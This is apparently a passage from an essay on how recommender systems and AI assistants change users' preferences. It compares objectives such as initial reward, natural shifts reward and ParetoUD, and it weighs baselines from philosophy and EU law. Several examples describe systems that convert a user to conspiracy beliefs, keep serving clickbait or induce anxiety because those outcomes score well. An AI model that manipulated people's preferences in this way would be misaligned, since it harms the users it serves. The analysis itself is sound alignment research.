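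Lock-in happens because the content a believer values also keeps him a believer, even though the formula does not reward keeping a person's preferences the same. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, since he would keep asking for the same content as long as he remained a believer.

Initial reward can also lead a system to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man named Derek, whose one great ambition is to be a poet, though he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to do so. Once he is a poet, he will hate it, and his life will score −10 at every step under his new preferences. But that life scores highly under his initial preferences, so the assistant never stops encouraging him.

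Derek's assistant has no instrumental control incentive over his preferences, because changing them doesn't raise its score. His unhappiness is a side effect of living a life he once wanted. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which an objective creates an *incentive for influence* if every optimal policy changes how the person's preferences develop, whether or not the system gains from the change. By that definition, the assistant does have an incentive to influence Derek. Farquhar and colleagues would classify him as an unstable case, and they don't claim that their method makes such cases safe.

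### Scoring by natural change

*Natural shifts reward* replaces the initial preferences with those the person would have had at each step if the system had done nothing:

maximise E[Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)].

The probability P weights each state of mind by how likely it would have been at that step under inaction. Carroll and colleagues trace this objective to both the path-specific formula and the natural preference shifts in the 2022 paper.

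Training under baseline preferences solves much of the lock-in problem. If Bob starts as a believer and would return to his former self after one step without the system, the system shows him one conspiracy video and then stops, because each video from the second step onwards scores −100. But if the designer restarts the baseline at every decision, as path-specific objectives do, the system treats every step as the first, when Bob is still a believer. It shows him another video each time, and he never returns to his former self.

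If the baseline starts only once, however, the score ignores harm the system has already done. In the paper's clickbait example, a user enjoys clickbait at first but loses trust in the recommendations after seeing it. The default is ordinary news, under which she would have kept her trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting user values clickbait at 6 and news at 5, and that a disillusioned one values clickbait at −5 and news at 1. Natural shifts reward gives every piece of clickbait 6 points, so the system keeps showing it to a user who now values it at −5. Scoring by her actual preferences over a long enough horizon would have revealed the damage.

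Scoring by baseline preferences therefore hides both the losses and the gains from influence. This matters more when people's later complaints are the best evidence that something has gone wrong than when the harm lies in what they come to want, as it does for Bob.

### Comparing every policy with inaction

The zero-influence limit from the previous section, which Carroll and colleagues call *constrained real-time reward*, keeps preferences on the course they would take under inaction:

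maximise E[Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)], subject to P(θ₀, θ₁, … | policy) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction).

Which behavior the rule permits depends heavily on the default. If clickbait were the default in the clickbait example, inaction would leave the user disillusioned, so the system would have to disillusion her too, and a recommender that kept her trust would break the rule.

Carroll and colleagues' other proposal, *ParetoUD*, allows influence but requires everyone the person could become to approve. Let EU_θ(π) be the total reward that policy π is expected to bring, with θ scoring every step. A policy is *unambiguously desirable*, the "UD" in the name, if

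EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could reach.

The system must also choose a *Pareto-efficient* policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one θ without being worse for another. Each version of the person compares the policy with inaction on her own scale, so the designer doesn't have to add one version's points to another's.

In one of their examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. A system may therefore encourage either career, although the criterion gives it no way to choose between them.

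With Bob, the criterion rules out everything except inaction. Ordinary Bob values each conspiracy video 110 points below doing nothing, so no policy that shows even one can pass, however much a believer would enjoy it. That is probably right for Bob, but the criterion also rejects any policy that a believer would like less than inaction. Suppose the system could offer a course on checking sources, which ordinary Bob values at 30 instead of 10 for inaction, and a believer at −150 instead of −100. The course fails because of the believer's preferences, even though ordinary Bob wants it and would never become a believer unless the system converted him.

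Unanimous approval can also leave a person worse off by his own later judgement. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD allows this because every version of Charlie prefers drinking two units to one. Yet his daily score falls from −1 by his old standard to −5 by his new one, partly because he is now anxious.

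The table shows the best policy for each objective in four of the examples. The clickbait results come from two-step runs, and Bob starts as his ordinary self.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Convert him (3 steps or more) | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step | Leave him alone |
| Initial reward | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait | Make him aim for three |
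| Natural shifts reward | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait | Make him aim for three |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News | Leave him alone |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News | Make him aim for three |

News is the default in the clickbait example, so the constrained objective chooses inaction every time. Initial and natural shifts reward give the same answers because inaction wouldn't change anyone's preferences in these examples, and the two would differ for someone who was going to change anyway. Carroll and colleagues built the examples to expose weaknesses, so the table doesn't show how often each objective would fail on a real platform. (A formula also can't tell whether a change is welcome, since Bob's numbers would fit an example in which the influence is a nudge to exercise.)

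Restarting the initial-reward baseline at every decision, using the person's current preferences instead of her original ones, improves some of these results. The assistant stops encouraging Derek once he is unhappy, and the recommender returns to news once the user is disillusioned. But the assistant still makes Derek a poet, and the recommender still shows the first piece of clickbait. A system trained this way would also keep showing Bob conspiracy videos if something had already made him a believer.

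### Whether to judge by inaction at all

Kanwal and Tran (2026), whose paper on constructive alignment builds on the Dynamic Reward MDP, call ParetoUD highly conservative because inaction always satisfies it. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction will often be the only policy that does. They suggest that a designer who finds no unambiguously good action should ask whether to build the system at all.

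But many institutions shape preferences on purpose, as Kanwal and Tran point out. Schools try to teach fairness and tolerance, and public health campaigns treat the wish to smoke as partly a product of addiction and misinformation. Suppose an assistant could help a smoker who wouldn't quit alone. Under ParetoUD, the version of her that most wants a cigarette could veto the help. Natural shifts reward would score the help by the preferences she would have if she were still smoking, so it would support quitting only if she already wanted to quit.

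These objectives also need scores from versions of a person that may not exist yet. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows these scores, and outline a way to learn them from many people at once. The designer would ask people who are believers now, instead of asking Bob how he would feel as one, and would assume that people in the same cognitive state judge things the same way. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people's stated preferences depend on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or price them. ParetoUD is sensitive to such differences, because a small error in one version's scores can cause a policy that every version approves of to fail.

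## Is any baseline more than a convention?

Suppose the platform is choosing between two new policies for Maya's feed. After a year, policy A would leave her interest in political news at 32 and policy B at 24. An auditor wants to know which policy shifts her interest less, in either direction.

| Baseline | Maya's interest under the baseline | Size of shift, policy A | Size of shift, policy B | Smaller shift |
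|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own starting point | 20 | 12 | 4 | B |
| Random feed | 26 | 6 | 2 | B |
| No feed | 30 | 2 | 6 | A |
| Chronological feed | 42 | 10 | 18 | A |

If a regulator told the platform to use whichever policy changed people less, the choice of baseline would decide which policy Maya got.

The halfway point between 32 and 24 is 28. Policy A ranks better under any baseline above 28 and policy B under any baseline below it, so the ranking flips only when two baselines fall on opposite sides of the halfway point. Often they fall on the same side. Maya's existing feed would leave her at 50, and the halfway point between that and policy A is 41. Only the chronological baseline is above 41, and only by one point. The ranking of the long-horizon and myopic recommenders in the 2022 simulation also held under both baselines.

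Policy A leaves Maya 8 points more interested in politics than policy B in every row. The auditor needs a baseline only to say which policy changes her less. Calling the baseline a convention means that the facts about Maya don't determine which one to use, so people have to choose. Similarly, which mountain is highest depends on where height is measured from. Nobody disputes that Everest is the highest above sea level, or that the summit of Chimborazo in Ecuador is farther from the centre of the Earth because the planet bulges at the equator.

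### The case for natural drift

Natural drift, the way Maya would have changed without the system, has the best claim to be more than a convention. One argument for it is that outside events, such as an election, happen with or without the feed, so the feed caused any difference between the two paths. Neither the frozen baseline nor another feed isolates that effect.

The other argument is that engineers and regulators have no obvious right to decide what Maya should care about. If they compare her with the person she would have become without the AI system, they can leave that to her and the influence of her friends and reading. Carroll and colleagues made a similar argument when they proposed safe shifts in 2022.

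The causal argument is sound, but what "without the system" means depends on what Maya would do instead, as it did in the withdrawal experiments. Carroll and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice, but argue that the idea is still useful for theory, and that designers who can't define it in some setting have all the more reason to be careful about influence there. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't give auditors the number they need for comparison.

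### Drift has causes too

A more serious problem with the argument from authority is that it treats who Maya would have become without the feed as her own doing, when only part of it would be. Without the feed she would still see advertising designed to make her want things, and her friends would still repeat what other platforms showed them. If she lost her job, she might come to want whatever brought relief soonest, which Kanwal and Tran say scarcity tends to cause. They also cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes what people want from work, how much risk they accept and how readily they obey.

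Kanwal and Tran's concession about baselines for people with an addiction also covers people whose existing course reflects discrimination or violence. Suppose a man's hostility towards his immigrant neighbours would have risen from 40 to 60 over a year because of what he hears at work, but a feed of ordinary local stories keeps it at 40 instead. Compared with natural drift, the feed has shifted him by 20 points. A feed that raised another man's hostility from 40 to 60, when it would otherwise have stayed at 40, would get the same score.

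In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster calls preferences *adaptive* when they adjust to what is available without the person intending it, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A girl in a village where girls leave school at twelve may sincerely say that she doesn't want to study. With natural drift as the baseline, an app that made her curious about physics would count as causing a large shift. Elster was objecting to utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, since a society could do well on that test by getting people to want very little. Using natural drift as a standard has the same weakness, because it protects whatever wants a person's circumstances would have produced.

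Elster separates adaptation from learning by checking whether a preference lasts when the options change back. Suppose a woman moves from a village to a city and comes to prefer city life. If she still prefers it after moving back, she has probably learned something about the two places. If her preference switches with every move, she has only adapted. Auditors could borrow this test, but it is easy to misapply. On X, people's opinions seemed to persist after they stopped using the algorithm, which looks like learning. But many of them were probably still following the accounts it had led them to, so their options hadn't changed back.

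Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that an adaptive preference is worth pursuing if the person would endorse it on reflection. A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess hasn't necessarily fooled herself. But this test requires someone to judge which adaptations people would endorse, and the appeal of natural drift was that it required no such judgements.

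The causal argument still holds despite these objections. The local-news feed did shift the first man by 20 points, and an auditor can report this and add that the shift was for the better. Natural drift is a reasonable baseline for measuring how much a system changed someone, but a much weaker guide to how the person ought to have turned out.

### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues (2024) give another reason to keep the size of a change separate from its value. In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Exercise energises her, and she then scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for days when she will be tired again. Bob's scores in the conspiracy video example are the same and arranged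 in the same way, yet most people would want a system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana.

An objective calculated only from these numbers has to treat the two cases alike. If it is right to protect Bob and right to nudge Diana, no such objective gets both right. Carroll and colleagues imagine a single environment that starts at random in one story or the other, where any general rule must go wrong at least half the time. They accept that nudging Diana may be wrong, since she may be entitled to some peace when she is tired. They also accept that the result depends partly on what the model leaves out. A designer who recorded everything relevant about Bob and Diana could tell them apart, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this in practice.

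The same applies to baselines. If the trainer does nothing, Diana stays tired, and if the recommender does nothing, Bob keeps his original views. The induced shift is therefore the same in both stories under the inaction baseline, and also under the frozen baseline. A baseline can help an auditor establish that a system changed someone and by how much, but deciding whether it should have requires other information, such as whether the person wanted to change or how the change came about.

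### Threats, wages and harm

Philosophers and lawyers have argued over baselines for much longer than computer scientists have. In his essay *Coercion* (1969), Robert Nozick distinguishes threats from offers by comparing them with the normal or expected course of events. Roughly, a threat would make a person worse off than that baseline, and an offer would make her better off. "Expected" can mean what will probably happen or what morality requires, and these can differ. In one of Nozick's examples, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what the owner usually does, but a threat compared with what he ought to do.

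The same ambiguity affects feeds. Suppose a teenager's interest in dieting was 70 with a platform's old feed, is 50 with its new feed, and would be 30 without an account. The new feed has lowered her interest by 20 points if the baseline is the platform's usual conduct, but raised it by 20 if the baseline is no account. Using usual conduct as the baseline also perversely makes a platform's next policy look better the worse the platform has behaved in the past.

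When the predicted and the morally required courses differ, Nozick suggests using whichever one the person receiving the proposal prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten at all, so the owner's proposal is a threat. This doesn't carry over well to preference change, because the feed has been changing the teenager's preference, while the slave's is independent of the proposal. At 70 she might well prefer the old feed, and under Nozick's rule the platform's own influence would then determine the baseline.

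Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) relies more openly on moral judgement. In one of its cases, a man finds someone drowning and proposes to rescue him for $10,000. Whether this is a threat depends on whether the man already has a duty to attempt the rescue, which further facts about the water or the money would not settle. If he has that duty, he is threatening to withhold something he owes.

The human tutor that Kanwal and Tran suggest as a baseline for educational software is best understood in Wertheimer's way. Suppose a pupil's interest in mathematics would be 20 with no help, 60 with a good tutor and 55 with the software. The software has then raised her interest by 35 points compared with no help, but left it 5 points lower than a good tutor would have. The tutor baseline describes what a pupil could reasonably hope for from someone who takes on the job of teaching her, rather than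 predicting what would happen without the software, since most pupils never have a tutor. It makes sense because people broadly agree on what good tutors do. An equivalent for a video feed is harder to name, because a librarian, a newspaper editor and a friend with good taste would all recommend different things.

Lawyers have argued over a similar mistake, treating existing arrangements as if nobody had made them. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Cass Sunstein argues in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987) that the Court took the existing market and its distribution of wealth as a neutral starting point, so any departure looked like partisan interference. But the market rested on rules of property and contract that governments had also made. By 1937, the Court's baseline had changed. When it upheld a minimum wage in *West Coast Hotel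 v. Parrish*, it described low pay as in effect a subsidy from the community to the employer.

Natural drift can mislead in the same way if an auditor treats it as free of interference. Companies, governments and families were shaping Maya's preferences before she opened the app. Carroll and colleagues (2024) recognise a version of this problem when they warn that cautious objectives risk privileging inaction. Sunstein's argument applies less to the narrower question of what one company did. It is fair to hold advertising and poverty constant when measuring a feed's effect, just as a doctor holds a patient's diet constant when testing a drug, but it would be a mistake to conclude that those influences are harmless.

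Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern separate the two questions formally in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). Roughly, they define an event as harming someone if it causes her an outcome worse than both a default level and the outcome she would have had under some alternative. Suppose a feed makes Maya anxious and lowers her well-being from 7 to 4, and a rival app would have done the same if she had used it instead. Simply comparing her well-being with what it would otherwise have been shows no harm. If both companies used this defence, neither would be responsible for her anxiety.

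Their definition avoids this because its account of causation allows certain facts to be held fixed, such as the fact that Maya never opened the rival app. With that fixed, the feed caused the fall from 7 to 4, which counts as harm if the default is 7. It wouldn't count as harm if the default were 3, which someone might defend on the grounds that everyone on social media should expect to feel anxious. The default depends on context and norms, and people can disagree about it, so even a precise theory of harm needs a judgement about how well off a person should be, as well as an account of causation.

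### What an ideal user would come to want

If ordinary drift lacks authority as a baseline, an idealised version might have it. The omniscient user of the 2022 paper, who sees all the content and controls her own tastes, resembles figures that philosophers have proposed. Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite Roderick Firth's ideal observer, who knows and perceives everything, and Richard Brandt's more modest one, who is well informed, imaginative, impartial and calm but otherwise normal. They also cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should aim for what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

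This is partly right. If Maya would lose interest in a commentator on learning that he invents his stories, her present interest in him deserves less weight. But nobody can reach this ideal, and it leaves a lot unsettled. Maya could know every political video on the platform without knowing how much of her life to spend on politics. And someone who could take in millions of videos would be so unlike her that it isn't clear why that person's tastes should determine Maya's.

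A user with full control over her preferences would also need some basis for choosing them. If a simulated user in the 2022 paper could choose her tastes freely and cared only about how rewarding they would be, she would probably settle near 270 degrees, where the engagement-maximising recommender pushed people. Without some view about which tastes are worth having, an ideal user could end up with the same tastes as a manipulated one.

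### Asking people how they want to change

Another possible foundation for a baseline is what people want for themselves. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin argue that people want some of the changes they undergo, whether or not a recommender caused them. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wishing one enjoyed classical music or didn't want to smoke. On this view, a recommender that respected autonomy would have to take account of meta-preferences, and a measure that treated every departure from a baseline as suspect would wrongly include changes people want.

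Meta-preferences could help distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that their model expresses such preferences only indirectly, and suggest letting each version of a person score the change from one state of mind to another. Suppose tired Diana still scores a nudge at −100 but adds 200 for becoming someone who enjoys exercise. The nudge is now worth 100 to her, against 10 for being left alone. If Bob gives −200 to becoming a believer, each showing is worth −300 while he is himself. The two cases now have different numbers, so a designer can treat them differently.

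A person's meta-preferences can also conflict over time. In another example from the 2024 paper, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Both requests express meta-preferences, the first about how to treat her later preferences and the second about whether the first request still binds her. A rule that the first request always wins would stop Alice from ever changing her mind, but if the latest request always wins, the assistant could wear her down until she made the request it was steering her toward.

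A system might change a person's meta-preferences along with her preferences. The economist David George, whose *Preference Pollution* (2001) Carroll and colleagues discuss, argues that most changes affect only first-order preferences. Even when second-order preferences change, he thinks we can still judge whether a person is better off, as long as they don't change in step with the first-order ones. That is a reasonable reply for advertising, which may make a smoker crave cigarettes without making him glad to crave them. It is less reassuring for a chatbot that someone confides in every day, because the chatbot could change both what he wants and what sort of person he hopes to be.

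People may have no meta-preference about most changes. Few have considered, for example, how interested in cycling videos they would like to be. Even a clear meta-preference doesn't remove the need for a baseline. If Maya wants to care less about politics and her interest rises by 10 points, the auditor knows the change is unwelcome but still has to work out whether the feed or the election caused it.

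Users could instead choose the baseline themselves. Cen and colleagues come close to this by building the baseline feed from content that users have agreed to see. They argue that a legal definition of acceptable content would only move power from companies to lawmakers, bypassing users. They also borrow a free speech argument from the legal scholar Daphne Keller, that a creator has little basis for complaint if she loses her audience because people chose not to follow her. They acknowledge that consent is poorly defined on social media.

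Taken literally, a user-chosen baseline would be a setting where Maya chose whether to be compared with her old self, with who she would be if she had a chronological feed, or with who she would be if she had no feed. Her choice would probably depend on how interested in politics she was that day, and many people would keep the platform's default, as most people in the X experiment had done with their feed. The choice would mean more if Maya made it when she joined and could change it only after a delay, but when she joined she would know little about what the feed might do to her.

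### Judging how the change happened

Some tests look at how a person changed, without comparing her to what she would otherwise have become. John Christman's test, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), sets three conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire. First, she didn't resist its development when she attended to how it was forming, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance isn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

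The test involves a hypothetical, since most people don't watch their tastes form. But whether Maya would object to the process is easier to investigate than what she would otherwise have wanted. An auditor could show her a record of the year, in which the feed offered more politics each time she paused on a political video, and ask whether she minds. She might be content with a 20-point shift that came from following a subject she found important, but angry about a 5-point shift caused by misleading headlines.

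People who have changed a great deal may be the least likely to object. As a believer, Bob would probably look at the record of his conversion and be grateful that he converted. Christman could reply that conspiracy content inhibits reflection, so Bob's approval doesn't count. But to apply that test, an auditor has to decide how much reflection is normal. A feed that starts the next video after three seconds leaves less time to think than a book does, and perhaps about as much as television. Whether the feed inhibits reflection depends on which of these it is compared with, so the auditor still has to choose a baseline.

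Philosophers who study nudges have tried similar tests. *'As Judged By Themselves'* (L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, 2019) treats a nudge as legitimate if the person is better off by her own judgement afterwards, a test Bob's conversion would pass. Carroll and colleagues (2024) report Richard Pettigrew's objection that a manipulative nudge can produce the judgement that approves it. In *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2022), Pettigrew requires the person to approve both before and after, which rules out converting Bob but not necessarily nudging Diana. He distinguishes what a person values at one moment from an overall view that also gives weight to her values at other times, so Diana may dislike a nudge while she is tired and still approve of it overall.

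Both tests still need a baseline, because "better off" means better off than something. The obvious comparison for a single nudge is not nudging, but a feed that someone has used for ten years could be compared with many alternatives, none of them obvious.

Kanwal and Tran also propose constraints that don't mention a reference policy. *Inner coherence* limits how much a person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values conflict with each other over time. *Reflective endorsement* limits how much she would regret the whole course when judging it by her preferences at the end, so it has the same trouble with Bob as Paul and Sunstein's test. *Epistemic integrity* requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences are not expected to grow from one step to the next.

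Without a baseline, a system can violate these constraints because of things it didn't do. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit has a conflict score of 0.3 every day. With no discounting, the total after 100 days is 30, so her assistant would fail a tolerance of 20 even if it only told her the weather. Kanwal and Tran describe the tolerance as the amount of conflict a system may *induce*, but their formula adds up all the conflict, whatever its source. The rule on epistemic integrity has the same problem. If a false rumour spreads through Maya's town, her errors will grow, and a system that says nothing about it will break the rule. Measuring only the system's share requires estimating how conflicted or mistaken the person would have been without it.

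Process tests are better at identifying lies and hidden pressure, which are objectionable even when they change nobody's preferences much. They are worse at identifying slow changes spread over many people. If a feed moved a million users slightly in one political direction through ordinary posts, few would object to anything in their own records, and only a comparison with another group would reveal the shift.

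### How the law settles it

Regulators have to act before philosophers settle this question. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they "would not have otherwise taken", and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

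This combines a process test with a counterfactual, and the Act doesn't define "otherwise". Since the wording attaches the counterfactual to the technique, the natural comparison is with the same system without the technique. Suppose a shopping chatbot falsely tells a customer that a loan offer ends tonight, and she takes out a loan she can't afford. The question is whether she would have taken it after the same conversation without the lie. Answering it doesn't require imagining her life without chatbots or deciding whether her taste for expensive furniture was really her own.

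The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices interpret this part of the Act alongside EU consumer law and exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 uses almost the same phrase, referring to a decision the consumer "would not have taken otherwise". Its main benchmark is the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. If a practice targets a particular group, such as children, the benchmark is an average member of that group. The recitals add that the average consumer test is not a statistical one, and that courts and authorities should use their own judgement.

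Consumer law stipulates a baseline. A court can consider what a person with certain qualities, such as being "reasonably well informed", would have done, and lawmakers chose those qualities. It doesn't have to estimate what a particular customer would have done, which can't be observed because of Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference. "Reasonably well informed" is partly a description of consumers and partly a decision about how much care to expect of them. If the law assumed more gullible consumers, more advertisements would be illegal, even if the advertisements stayed the same.

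The stipulation works best for single decisions. If a feed raises Maya's interest in politics over a year without lying to her, and each day she watches what she then wants to watch, it is hard to identify a decision she would not otherwise have taken. A slow change in her preferences could alter thousands of small choices without meeting the Act's test. Article 5 separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. That ban doesn't mention decisions a person would not have taken, but it does refer to materially distorting someone's behaviour, which still implies some idea of what the behaviour would have been without the distortion.

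### Choosing a convention for a purpose

None of these foundations establishes a single correct baseline, but some baselines are still better than others for a given purpose. By convention, we measure a mountain's height from sea level, though we could measure it from the centre of the Earth. A climber who used distance from the centre to decide how much oxygen to carry could die, because the air gets thinner with height above the sea.

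A parent deciding about an account, a school choosing between software and a tutor, and a customer who was lied to need different baselines because they are asking about different alternatives. Their baselines therefore don't conflict, and each question has a factual answer that researchers can try to estimate.

Some baselines are poor for almost any purpose. A platform's own past conduct is one, because the platform could improve its later score by behaving worse now. A baseline that nobody can estimate, such as the omniscient user, may help people think about what they value, but an auditor can't test a feed against it.

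Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare the problem posed by changing preferences to the impossibility results about combining many people's preferences. No voting rule satisfies every reasonable condition, but people still hold elections and can tell a flawed voting rule from a rigged one. Carroll and colleagues hope that designers can similarly find acceptable trade-offs without a theory of which is best.

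Much of the rigging of baselines could come from choosing them after the results are in. A platform that had already seen Maya's results could defend either of its new policies. It could choose no feed as the baseline to get approval for policy A, or the random feed to get approval for policy B, and report a shift of 2 points either way. A regulator could prevent this by making the platform name and justify its baseline before the trial begins.
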